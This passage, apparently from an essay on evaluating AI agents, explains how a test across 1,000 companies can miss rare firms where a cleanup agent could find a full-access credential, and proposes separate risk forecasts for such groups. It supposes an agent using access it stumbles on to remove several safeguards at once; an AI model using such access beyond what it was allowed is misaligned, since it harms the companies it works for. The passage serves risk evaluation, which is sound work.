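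In the cleanup example, suppose 1 company in 10,000 keeps a credential with full access where the agent can find it. A test that covers 1,000 companies has about a 90% chance of including none of them. The ten highest scores would come from companies with safer credentials. The line would describe how risk varies among those companies, so it couldn't predict the jump in risk at the few companies where one mistake removes several barriers at once. An evaluator who suspects such a group exists can test it separately, make one forecast for companies with full-access credentials and another for the rest, and weight each forecast by the number of runs its group will have.
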